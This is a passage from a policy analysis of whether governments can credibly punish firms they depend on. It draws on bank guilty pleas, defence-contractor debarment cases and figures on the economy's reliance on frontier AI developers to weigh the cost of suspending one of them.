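The government let Arthur Andersen fail, but its collapse made other companies harder to prosecute. The Justice Department made two or three deferred or non-prosecution agreements a year from 2000 to 2002, and an average of nearly 30 a year from 2006 to 2013. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* attributes part of this increase to defence lawyers, who kept telling prosecutors about Andersen's innocent employees.

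Arthur Andersen's collapse is weak evidence that convictions generally destroy companies. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, used a public database of convicted organizations to trace what happened to the publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. According to figures from his draft, reported in Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 of the 51 companies were still trading on the same exchange, with no merger or change of name, and 11 had merged or been bought on favourable terms. The other four had failed, but Markoff could not reasonably attribute any of those failures to the conviction. He concluded that prosecutors should seek convictions much more often and keep deferred prosecution for extraordinary cases.

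His finding is good evidence that an ordinary company can survive a conviction, but weaker evidence about a bank like HSBC. If prosecutors gave agreements to the companies they thought most fragile, the 51 convicted companies would be more likely than average to survive. Guilty pleas from financial firms were also rare in those years. And the sample is too small to rule out a modest risk. If every conviction had a 5 per cent chance of destroying the company, all 51 would still survive about 7 per cent of the time. A risk of that size might be acceptable for most companies, but it is less acceptable for a bank whose failure could spread to others.

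Markoff partly allowed for this himself by proposing that prosecutors ask whether a conviction would threaten a company's core business, and treat such companies separately. Andersen fits this description because an auditor's business depends on its credibility, and Andersen was charged with destroying documents. HSBC would also fit if a conviction endangered its ability to clear dollars. Under Markoff's test, the outcome for a bank therefore depends largely on what its regulators do after a conviction.

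### The guilty pleas of 2014

Seventeen months after the HSBC settlement, Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to conspiring to help American customers evade tax and paid about $2.6 billion. The bank had offered a plea from a subsidiary, but prosecutors insisted on one from the parent company. DealBook's *Credit Suisse Pleads Guilty in Tax Evasion Case* (2014) reported that the prosecutors saw the case as their chance to show that no bank was too big to jail.

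They prepared for it over several months. Business Standard's *Credit Suisse pleads guilty, fined $2.6 bn* describes a document in which prosecutors set out the chain reaction that a plea might start, including the power of some regulators to withdraw a bank's charter. Then they tried to stop the chain at each link:

- The Federal Reserve and Benjamin Lawsky, New York State's banking regulator, agreed to punish the bank without ending its licence to operate.
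- The Securities and Exchange Commission gave it a temporary exemption from a law that would have cost it its investment-adviser licence, and a waiver so that it could keep taking part in private share offerings.
- State governments promised that it could go on operating locally.
- The authorities announced the plea after the American stock markets had closed.

Two days after Credit Suisse's plea, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York said that the bank could keep trading government securities with it as a primary dealer. Holder, who announced the plea, called the coordination with regulators "imperative". Credit Suisse's chief executive kept his job and said that the plea would have no material impact on operations.

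BNP Paribas, with more than $2.4 trillion in assets, followed about six weeks later. It pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate American sanctions and paid $8.9 billion. President Hollande had intervened for the bank, as Osborne had for HSBC, by writing to President Obama that the expected fine was "disproportionate", Fortune (2014) reported. Obama replied that American presidents do not meddle in prosecutions, according to The Global Treasurer's *Obama Dismisses Intervention over BNP Paribas Fine* (2014). Foreign pressure alone therefore does not explain the leniency of 2012.

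Lawsky's office had a narrower mandate than the Treasury or the Justice Department, but banks had reason to take him seriously. In August 2012 he had ordered Standard Chartered, another British bank, to answer charges of illegal dealings with Iran, with its New York licence at risk, and the bank settled within eight days. This embarrassed the federal agencies, and Treasury emails describe them rushing to finish the HSBC case before he could do the same again. In BNP's case he demanded not only money but also the departure of 13 employees, including the group's chief operating officer. He also suspended the bank's right to clear dollars through its New York branch and other affiliates for one year, but only for the business lines at the centre of the misconduct. Banker & Tradesman reported that accepting the ban was one condition for keeping the New York licence, the loss of which would in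 effect have put the bank out of business.

Of the penalties imposed in these cases, the ban came closest to a severe sanction. It belongs on the fifth tier of the enforcement pyramid, temporary suspension, which the charter rule skips. It did not begin until January 2015, so customers had six months to prepare and BNP had time to arrange for another bank to clear the affected payments. When the ban was announced, BNP's finance director said he saw no "massive uncertainty" among clients. A regulator could design a similar order against an AI developer, with limits on its products and a start date announced in advance, but customers would need another supplier to turn to, as BNP's did.

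### How real was the danger?

Two banks survived guilty pleas, but both had the promises, so their survival does not prove that HSBC would have survived one. Newsweek reported that the officials in the BNP talks all thought a bank could survive a plea but usually not an indictment. That makes sense, because a plea comes with settled terms, while an indictment leaves customers uncertain for months, as happened to Andersen's clients.

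In the 2014 cases, admitting a crime drove away few customers. Most of the danger to a bank came from losing its licences, or from other banks believing it would lose them, and both depended on a few officials whom prosecutors could telephone. Once those officials had promised to leave the licences alone, q was close to zero. The fear of 2012 was reasonable for a guilty plea that took the markets by surprise, but much less so for a planned one, which is what the FSA had asked for.

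The Justice Department might have been able to plan a guilty plea for HSBC that left its charter in place, but this would have been harder than it was for Credit Suisse and BNP in 2014. The charter rule does not cover those two banks' tax and sanctions offences, and their New York licences depended mainly on Lawsky and the Federal Reserve. HSBC's American bank had a national charter and so answered to the Comptroller. For a Bank Secrecy Act plea, however, the Comptroller could choose whether to hold a hearing on revoking the charter, and his staff expected him to decide in consultation with the Deputy Attorney General. The committee's staff mention no attempt to get a promise from him.

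Promises of this kind also set a precedent. Gandel (2014), in *Credit Suisse got off easy*, pointed out that regulators regularly ban smaller financial firms from some activities after misconduct, and predicted that every other bank would now demand the concessions Credit Suisse had received. The law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges advised clients that they could argue that fairness forbids criminal charges unless the government first obtains similar assurances. A prosecutor who accepts that argument can convict a large bank only after removing most of the consequences that make a conviction worse than a settlement.

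Even this option is limited for the largest American banks, most of which hold national charters. DealBook reported that Thomas Curry, then Comptroller of the Currency, had warned prosecutors that the law could force him to reconsider a convicted bank's charter. If the conviction were specifically for money laundering, he would have to schedule a hearing on the charter, and he could hardly promise the outcome in advance.

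## Why are large defence contractors so rarely shut out of government work?

Much of the third-party harm from punishing a defence contractor falls on the government, which is the company's main customer, whereas the harm from punishing a bank falls mostly on depositors, trading partners and markets. The government can also stop buying from a contractor without a trial, a penalty that prosecutors of banks lack. A long exclusion would be a severe sanction for a company that depends on military orders. American officials often exclude small firms but hardly ever exclude the largest contractors.

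### The rules on exclusion

Suspension shuts a company out of new federal contracts while an investigation or court case is under way, and debarment shuts it out for a fixed period afterwards. Both come under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Debarment, Suspension, and Ineligibility*, a part of the government's purchasing rules. Agencies may use them only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment". (The supply-chain risk designation that the Pentagon tried to use against Anthropic comes under separate rules.)

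Each agency has a suspending and debarring official who decides whether to exclude a company from government work. To suspend a company, the official needs "adequate evidence" of fraud, bribery or another serious offence, and an indictment is enough. The suspension must end after 12 months, or 18 if a prosecutor asks for more time, unless legal proceedings have begun by then. Debarment requires a conviction, a civil judgment or a preponderance of the evidence, and should generally last no more than three years. Either measure applies across the whole executive branch, but the official can limit it to particular divisions or products.

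Officials never have to exclude a company. Even after a conviction, the company can argue that it is now responsible by showing that it has paid what it owes, disciplined the people involved and tightened its controls. In the condition for punishing, H + D > T + P + L, officials are supposed to count H, the harm that exclusion would prevent, but not D, the value of deterring others, because excluding one company to deter the rest would be a punishment. A contractor that expects to reform as soon as it is caught therefore has less to fear from exclusion than the rules first suggest.

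The rules do, by contrast, explicitly account for harm to the state. The head of an agency can keep buying from an excluded company by stating "compelling reasons" in writing. Existing contracts also continue unless the agency head orders otherwise, so a debarred shipyard could finish four submarines it had already contracted to build. Extending those contracts or adding new work also requires compelling reasons.

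### Who gets excluded

The Pentagon committed $334 billion in the financial years 2013 to 2017 to 168 contractors that had been involved in fraud cases, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Defense Contracting Fraud* (2018). The cases included indictments, settlements and convictions. Two major defence companies accounted for 76 per cent of the money, or about $254 billion. The department also listed the nine contractors, including Tab Construction Company and Megabite Electronics, that the government had excluded because of a fraud conviction in those years. None was a major contractor. The list leaves out companies excluded before a conviction or for other reasons.

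Crowell & Moring's *State Of Suspension/Debarment* (2016) covers exclusions of every kind, including those of American firms by the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency in the 2016 financial year. Of the 93 such firms whose size the law firm could establish, four were large, one excluded by each agency. Most of the Pentagon's more than 235,000 contractors are small, so an even-handed system would also exclude mostly small firms. The figures are therefore weaker evidence of favouritism than they look.

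The companies with the most government business seem to end their fraud cases with civil settlements. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on Contracting Fraud* (2011) identified 54 contractors that faced criminal fraud charges over ten years. Together they had received about $250 million from the Pentagon, an average of less than $5 million each. More than 300 other companies settled civil claims or lost civil cases. *Fraud Convictions and Settlements Won't Staunch Flow of Pentagon Contract Dollars*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put their contracts at more than $570 billion. Once a contractor has settled, the Pentagon presumes it is fit to receive contracts again if it shows no other problems.

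Large companies are occasionally suspended. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended IBM in 2008 over alleged procurement violations, according to Federal News Network's *DoD contracts went to excluded vendors* (2011). General Electric's aircraft-engine division pleaded guilty to diverting millions of dollars of military aid and was suspended for five days, according to POGO's *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002). Brian, who then ran POGO, testified in 2003 that no major contractor had been suspended or debarred in the previous decade.

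Officials are generally willing to exclude people and firms. In early 2026, *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting* (McAdams, Elling and colleagues, 2026) described exclusion as more common under the Trump administration, citing nearly 7,000 borrowers in Minnesota and more than 1,000 firms in a small-business programme. Large contractors are harder to exclude. *FCPA Sanctions*, a law article about companies that bribe foreign officials, calls this the "too big to debar" problem and attributes it to the government's dependence on a few large suppliers. Debarring one of them would leave fewer bidders for the next contract, eliminate jobs and cut an agency off from its favourite contractor.

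### Boeing's rockets

The Air Force did suspend part of Boeing in 2003, after finding that the company had held a large quantity of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents while the two competed for satellite launches. The Department of Justice counted more than 22,000 pages. The Air Force had divided 28 launches between the companies in 1998, and Boeing's low prices had won it 19 of them.

On 24 July 2003 the Air Force suspended the three Boeing units that ran its rocket business. It also moved seven of Boeing's launches to Lockheed, disqualified Boeing from three more and gave those to Lockheed too. The suspension ended on 4 March 2005, after a little over 19 months. In the Air Force's own report, *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*, Jablonski rounds this to 20 months and calls it the longest suspension of a major defence contractor.

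Officials at first expected Boeing's suspension to last two or three months, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003). The Air Force granted the first waiver in August 2003, within six weeks of the suspension. On 30 September it granted another so that Boeing could launch a spy satellite from California in 2005. According to the Air Force's announcement, *AIR FORCE AWARDS FINAL EELV BUY II* (2003), no other company in the programme could yet do the job. POGO's *Suspension and debarment* counts three waivers and treats them as evidence that the government "plays fast and loose" with its own rules.

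The waivers look more defensible because the Air Force also reduced its dependence on Boeing. Lockheed, Boeing's main rival, had no suitable launch pad on the West Coast, so the Air Force let it develop one and offered to help with the $220 million cost. Boeing lost at least ten launches, and Lockheed became able to do work that only Boeing could do before. The government pays to make a supplier replaceable, and the Department of Justice later noted that rebalancing the contracts had come "at great expense".

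The Air Force could suspend Boeing because it had a second launch supplier, and it lifted the ban partly because it wanted to keep two. Peter Teets, the acting Air Force secretary, said when he lifted it that having two proven launch systems was "imperative", as FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted* reported. Planning for the next competition, for 18 to 24 launches, resumed only then. In 2003 officials had hoped to hold that competition within months and to have Boeing back in time for it. It is unclear whether they waited for Boeing or delayed for other reasons, but the company was still able to compete for the largest award on offer.

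The suspension also didn't apply to Boeing's other divisions, which could sell aircraft to the Pentagon throughout. As with the partial ban on BNP Paribas's dollar clearing, officials were probably willing to keep the penalty in place for so long because it was narrow.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States by concealing safety information from the aviation regulator, but in January 2021 agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. Boeing promised to improve its compliance programme and paid about $2.5 billion, which was mostly compensation to airlines and included a criminal fine of $243.6 million.

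This first stage is weak evidence that dependence protected Boeing, because prosecutors were making similar deals with companies of every kind. But the government now had a formal charge against one of its largest suppliers. Under the present Federal Acquisition Regulation, such a charge has the same effect as an indictment, which is adequate evidence for suspending a contractor if the offence is one the regulation lists. A conspiracy to deceive a federal regulator would probably qualify. The charge stood from January 2021 until November 2025, and the Pentagon kept buying from Boeing throughout. In March 2025, President Trump announced that Boeing would build the Air Force's next fighter, the F-47.

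In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to put in place and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disagreed. Prosecutors had declared a breach by a company the country relies on, which companies with such agreements often doubt they will do. The deal that followed was milder than the declaration. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of $243.6 million (less than a day and a half of its revenue that year), spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor.

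Boeing's willingness to plead guilty suggests that its board did not seriously expect a long exclusion, even though a conviction would have given debarring officials clear grounds for one. The company could reasonably count on the officials' discretion, or at worst on waivers. Contractors have no equivalent of the charter rule for banks, so a conviction is easier to obtain and has less serious consequences.

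Judge Reed O'Connor rejected Boeing's plea agreement in December 2024. His objections concerned the monitor, including the role of diversity in the selection and the court's lack of a say, and were unrelated to the Pentagon's needs. The Justice Department could have renegotiated those terms or gone to the trial set for June 2025. Instead, under a new administration, it signed a non-prosecution agreement in May and asked him to dismiss the charge.

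Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, and could choose its own compliance consultant to replace the independent monitor, Fortune (2025) reported. The sum included the second fine and $444.5 million for the victims' families. The government argued that Boeing had improved and that the aviation regulator was watching it more closely, according to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administration's decision to drop Boeing criminal case*. O'Connor granted the dismissal in November although he thought the deal failed "to secure the necessary accountability". He said he had no authority to refuse it just because he disagreed with it. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court above him, rejected the families' challenge in March 2026.

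Dependence fits this last stage best, since the company's position improved after prosecutors had found it in breach. But the new administration was also easing off corporate prosecutions in general, which could explain the outcome too, and no published document gives the Pentagon's needs as the reason. The case does show that a company can avoid a conviction even after prosecutors find that it broke its agreement.

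### BAE and the Saudi threat

In Britain, the pressure came from the contractor's customer, Saudi Arabia. In July 2004 the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates major corruption, began looking into allegations that BAE Systems had paid bribes to win the Al-Yamamah contracts, a huge sale of military aircraft to the Saudis. Its director stopped the investigation on 14 December 2006. Saudi Arabia had threatened to withdraw diplomatic and intelligence co-operation, and BAE had lobbied for an end to the inquiry, according to *Serious Fraud Office win appeal in the House of Lords* (2008) by The Corner House and CAAT, two campaign groups that took the director to court.

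The groups won in the High Court, where *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008) held in April that the director had acted unlawfully. In the judges' view, an official could give in to such a threat only if he could show that he had no alternative. In July the House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously overturned the ruling. According to New Law Journal (2008), it found that the director had acted within his discretion in judging that the lives of British citizens outweighed the public interest in the investigation. The law lords called the Saudi threat "ugly and obviously unwelcome", and one of them, Baroness Hale, regretted having to overturn the ruling.

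The High Court's rule would have worked like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example. A foreign government that knew a British prosecutor could not lawfully give in would have had less reason to threaten him. But such a rule does harm if the threat is carried out anyway, and in this case the feared harm was a terrorist attack that shared intelligence might have prevented. The Lords left the decision with the official, so another foreign government could try the same thing.

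The OECD's convention against bribery was already supposed to prevent this outcome, since it forbids prosecutors to be influenced by national economic interest or relations with another state. Citing lost aircraft orders would have openly breached it, but an argument about saving lives was much harder to fault. The director may well have been sincere, but like the American prosecutors who asked about HSBC, he had to rely on other people's forecasts. His came from ministers and diplomats who also valued the Saudi relationship.

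BAE pleaded guilty in an American court in 2010 to charges that included making false statements about its efforts to prevent bribery, and paid a $400 million fine. The Pentagon's 2011 list of convicted contractors gives its debarment period as "None". A handful of very small companies have the same entry, so large contractors were not the only ones to avoid exclusion.

### SpaceX in 2025

On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, had about $22 billion in government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the capsule that carries American astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The only American alternative, Boeing's Starliner, had returned without its crew from its first crewed test flight the year before.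 Senator Warren wrote to the administration that retiring Dragon could seriously threaten its ability to carry astronauts and cargo.

Four days after Trump's threat, an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for a "scorecard" on each SpaceX contract, listing its value and whether another company could do the work. Unnamed people familiar with the review told The Wall Street Journal that officials had concluded most of the contracts were too important to the Defense Department and NASA to cancel, according to a summary of the Journal's account in *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). Only a few might face further scrutiny, according to The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can’t Quit Elon Musk’s SpaceX*.

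Much of the reason is that the government can come to depend on one supplier, as it has for rocket launches. In 2003 the Air Force could move seven launches from one company to another. By 2025 it had let one supplier get so far ahead that moving the work would have meant long delays. SpaceX was then due to make more than two dozen national-security launches over the next few years, and cancelling its contracts would probably have derailed the space operations of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump, Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program* (2025).

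The threat to SpaceX came from the president himself, who could overrule any agency and bear the political consequences, yet his officials found few contracts they could do without. SpaceX had not been accused of an offence, so the episode does not show how the government would treat it after a crime. But the government's dependence on SpaceX, which protected the company from what looked like retaliation, would presumably also protect it from a deserved penalty.

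Threats to cut future work were easier to believe. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Gulf Daily News, that Pentagon officials were considering a smaller role for SpaceX in a planned missile-defence system. Nobody yet depends on an unbuilt system, so a government can give that work to a competitor with much less disruption.

### Do compliance agreements work better?

Officials say that rare exclusions don't prove weakness, because exclusion exists to keep the government from dealing with unreliable suppliers, and a supplier that has reformed is no longer unreliable. They prefer administrative agreements, in which a company avoids exclusion by accepting conditions such as an outside monitor, ethics training or the removal of the managers involved. Agencies signed 47 of these in the 2023 financial year, according to the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee's *Section 873 Report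 to Congress*. The Pentagon also argues that officials should have discretion because convictions usually come years after the misconduct, and officials who can act before a conviction protect the government sooner.

In *Suspension And Debarment*, Robbins and Nguyen (2025), both former debarring officials, support much of this from experience. They write that companies now often approach the government before it sends any notice, and improve their compliance programmes to avoid exclusion. But they also call the number of exclusions "shockingly low". In the agencies they track, it fell from 415 in the 2024 financial year to 258 in 2025, the lowest in their ten years of counting. They list the threat of exclusion among the reasons companies improve, so the agreements depend partly on a penalty that large contractors seldom receive.

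Some lawyers, including in an article on JD Supra, argue that even indispensable contractors can be excluded, because an agency can debar a company and waive the ban for whatever it needs. Boeing's 20-month exclusion supports this. Waivers make exclusion less harmful to the government and so more credible, but only for work that another company could do. If everything a company sells to the government is indispensable, the waivers could cover all of it.

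The official argument also mixes a company's reliability with the harm that excluding it would do to others, and the two ought to be kept separate. Law360's *How Gov't Use Of Suspension And Debarment Has Evolved* noted that the interagency committee had justified administrative agreements partly by the need to preserve competition and American jobs, especially during the pandemic. Those are good reasons to spare a company, but they have no bearing on whether it is reliable, and they favour large employers in industries with few suppliers.

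If compliance agreements worked well, companies that signed them should offend less afterwards. Boeing's record is mixed. To lift the 2003 suspension, it accepted a retired general as compliance officer, and the Air Force kept the right to reinstate the suspension if Boeing was indicted or convicted. Its rocket business may well have reformed. The Pentagon's records list a $565 million settlement in 2006, but that covered older conduct, including the Lockheed documents. The deception over the 737 MAX came a decade later, in a different part of the company. Boeing made new compliance promises in 2021, and the prosecutors who accepted them said it had failed to keep them within three years.

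A long record of misconduct seldom leads to exclusion, even though officials are supposed to consider any "pattern or prior history of wrongdoing" under the Federal Acquisition Regulation. POGO's account of the main trends in its misconduct database gives 79 resolved cases for Lockheed Martin, 63 for Boeing and 59 for General Electric. These counts look worse than they are, because a company with more than 100,000 employees and thousands of contracts will collect more cases than a machine shop that is no more honest. Many of the cases were settlements in which the company admitted nothing, and some had nothing to do with defence. The counts therefore cannot show that agreements fail.

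The Pentagon has wavered on whether its remedies for contractor fraud are adequate. In an early version of its 2011 fraud report, quoted by DefenceTalk, it called the existing remedies "sufficient". In the final version, officials wrote that this was "not clear" and promised a further review. Congress asked again, in the defence authorization act for the 2018 financial year, how to penalize contractors repeatedly involved in fraud. The department answered in December 2018 that its inspector general does not recommend specific penalties.

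## How much do economies and governments depend on a few AI developers?

Officials reviewing SpaceX's contracts could check whether another company could do the work under each one. A similar review of an AI developer would be much harder because thousands of companies, as well as government offices, use its models. Figures on growth, revenue and debt give a rough idea of how much economies depend on AI, but they are much more informative about the industry than about any one company in it.

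### How much growth comes from AI?

Slok (2026), the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calculated in *The Daily Spark* in November that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to American growth over three quarters, or about 65 per cent of the total. He warned that he had not subtracted imports. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) had reported an estimate half the size of Slok's.

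Imports greatly reduce how much AI investment adds to GDP. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported chips and servers. The national accounts add $100 million of investment and subtract $75 million of imports, so GDP rises by only $25 million. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI-related investment and AI-related imports had about equal and opposite effects on growth in the third quarter of 2026.

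Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the AI boom's effect on GDP. Data centres and their equipment cost about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, but Furman estimated that building them had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market gains. If both the building boom and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after, which Furman described as "nothing resembling a recession". These estimates come from a single model and leave out any gains in productivity.

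The effect is also modest because AI construction takes workers and money away from other projects. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) cites widespread reports that businesses cannot find construction workers, and notes that construction other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. If AI construction stopped, some of its workers would return to other projects. Baker still thinks the boom leaves the economy vulnerable to a collapse.

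Many people use AI models, but most companies do not yet rely on them. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, although adoption was growing rapidly. Government use is harder to measure because some of it is classified. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the National Security Agency uses Anthropic's strongest model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

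### Who would lose money?

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). Over the same year, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in October, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

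Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that index funds and workplace pension plans could soon hold the shares, so if the government suspended Anthropic, many savers who never chose to invest in it would lose money.

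Anthropic has also promised very large sums to its suppliers. Whether or not it uses the computing power, it must pay Google a minimum of about $121 billion, Amazon about $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Its total spending on compute could reach $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Inter Capital also lists a contract with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. In June, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt to buy Google chips and lease them to Anthropic.

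These contracts would make a suspension more damaging to Anthropic than one would expect from its lost sales. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company still has to pay its suppliers. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and would lose both a customer and an investment if it failed. Both could lobby the officials deciding on a penalty.

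### The backstop dispute

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make it cheaper to borrow for chips and data centres. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Friar withdrew the word the same day. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

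Sacks's refusal was easy to make because no developer was failing. It would be harder to keep to if one were, for the reason Kydland and Prescott gave about dams on a flood plain. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who once worked on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, offers a thought experiment about how such a refusal might fail. In it, a quarrel with the government frightens off Anthropic's investors, and the company can no longer pay for its computing power. Its failure would damage the cloud companies that support much of the stock market, so the government guarantees its debts after all.

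Two later developments suggest that the government has grown more attached to the industry. In 2026 Sacks, who had left the post by then, said that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the US economy", according to AllMind's *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*. His claim overstates the dependence if Furman's estimates are roughly right, but it is consistent with what he said in 2025, because a country could do without any one developer and still need the industry as a whole. The Cairo Review reported that President Trump also showed interest in June in taking public stakes in the leading developers. If the government owned shares in a developer, it would lose money by punishing that company.

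### Could customers manage without one developer?

The leading models are close in strength. jhallard writes that in early 2026 the models at the top of leaderboards were replaced within weeks, or even days. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by 12 points a year, and the second-best model is 4 points behind the leader. A customer who had to switch to the second-best model would lose about four months of progress.

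A small gap between models can still matter to some customers. jhallard cites reports that staff at xAI, a competing developer, wrote software with Anthropic's Claude until Anthropic cut them off, and takes this as a sign that being even a few weeks behind on coding tools can matter. A company that had built its work around the better model would notice losing it, even if an average user did not.

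The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic is one measure of how fast a large customer can switch developers. In June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since their dispute earlier in the year (Fortune, 2026). It had an obvious reason to make switching sound easy, and after about four months as much as a third of the work may still have depended on Anthropic. A one-month suspension would end before such a customer had finished switching. Companies that already have access to several developers' models through one cloud service can probably switch much faster.

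The remaining developers would also need enough computing power to serve the new customers. If *n* developers of equal size share the market and the government suspends *k* of them, each of the others must carry *n*/(*n* − *k*) times its usual load. With four developers, one suspension would require each of the others to add a third more capacity, and two would require them to double it. Spare capacity is scarce, and Carollo and colleagues describe demand pushing up the price of memory chips. Cloud companies might rent the suspended developer's idle chips to its competitors, but only if its contracts allowed this.

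### What if they all break the same rule?

Suppose a law requires a month of safety tests before each release, and one developer skips them. Its competitors would lose a month on every model by complying, so they skip the tests too. The regulator can no longer rely on the others to replace the one it punishes, because they have all broken the law. Suspending all of them would leave American customers with older or weaker models, many of them Chinese. By jhallard's estimate, the American developers were about seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors in early 2026. The fear of helping a rival country is most reasonable in this situation.

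Economists have studied the same problem in banking. In a 2007 paper on banks that are "too many to fail", Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer showed that a regulator can let one bank fail, because healthy banks can buy it, but will want to rescue some when many fail together. This gives banks a reason to take the same risks. AI developers may likewise be less likely to face severe sanctions for breaking a rule if their competitors break it too.

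A regulator could suspend the developers one at a time. If there were four and each was suspended for a month, customers would always have three to choose from. The first company suspended would complain that it was losing customers to equally guilty competitors, and it might sue. Staggered suspensions also work only as punishment for past violations. If all four companies were running dangerous models, suspending one company would leave the other three companies' models in use. The regulator could instead order all four to withdraw only the dangerous product or feature, much as New York's regulator limited BNP Paribas's ban to certain business lines.

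### Can a developer threaten to leave?

A company facing a severe sanction might threaten to move abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the executive branch could easily stop a company that wanted to escape American control altogether. To do so, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and models.

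Chips are the main obstacle to a frontier developer moving abroad. Taking controlled chips out of the United States counts as an export even if nobody sells them, so the government can forbid it under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June. The developer would need to move millions of chips, far more than the few thousand that smugglers move at a time. If it left them behind, it would have to buy new ones, and the government could press foreign chip makers not to sell to it, because they depend on American equipment and software.

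Money and models would be almost as hard to move. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, without approval from Congress, after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Any international bank would have to refuse the company as a customer to keep doing business in the United States, and executives who moved the models anyway would risk prison.

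Like a government's threat to punish, a company's threat to relocate is therefore not credible, because carrying it out would not be in the company's interest. Even a 135-day suspension under the FRONTIER Act would be temporary, while a company that left would probably lose its American investors, its place at the frontier and most of its computing power. Redwood Research allows for an exception if a company were extremely far ahead of its competitors.

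The argument applies to the federal government but not to smaller jurisdictions. A company can move its headquarters from California to Texas, or withdraw a product from Europe, without the Commerce Department's permission. Researchers can leave too, and jhallard stresses that they are scarce and move easily between laboratories because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. However, if a suspension drove them to another American developer, the country would lose much less than if they went abroad.

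Developers also need the government for ordinary business. According to the Cairo Review, they need its help with chips, power, permits, government contracts and access to foreign markets. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Prospectuses routinely list even unlikely risks, but the government had already acted against Anthropic twice that year.

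A regulator can therefore largely ignore a developer's threat to leave the United States, but it still has to consider the harm the suspension itself would do to customers, investors and the state.

### What would a month's suspension cost?

In a month without sales, Anthropic would lose about $5.7 billion, based on its third-quarter revenue. Its "run rate", which projects recent sales over a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October, or about $6.8 billion a month. Even the higher figure is only about 0.2 per cent of what the American economy produces in a month. The $81.3 billion from the share sale would probably let the company survive the month and keep paying its suppliers.

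Lost sales are a poor measure of public harm because they overstate it when customers switch to a competitor and understate it when the software was worth much more to customers than its price. Official statistics do not help much, since the American national accounts have no line for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*).

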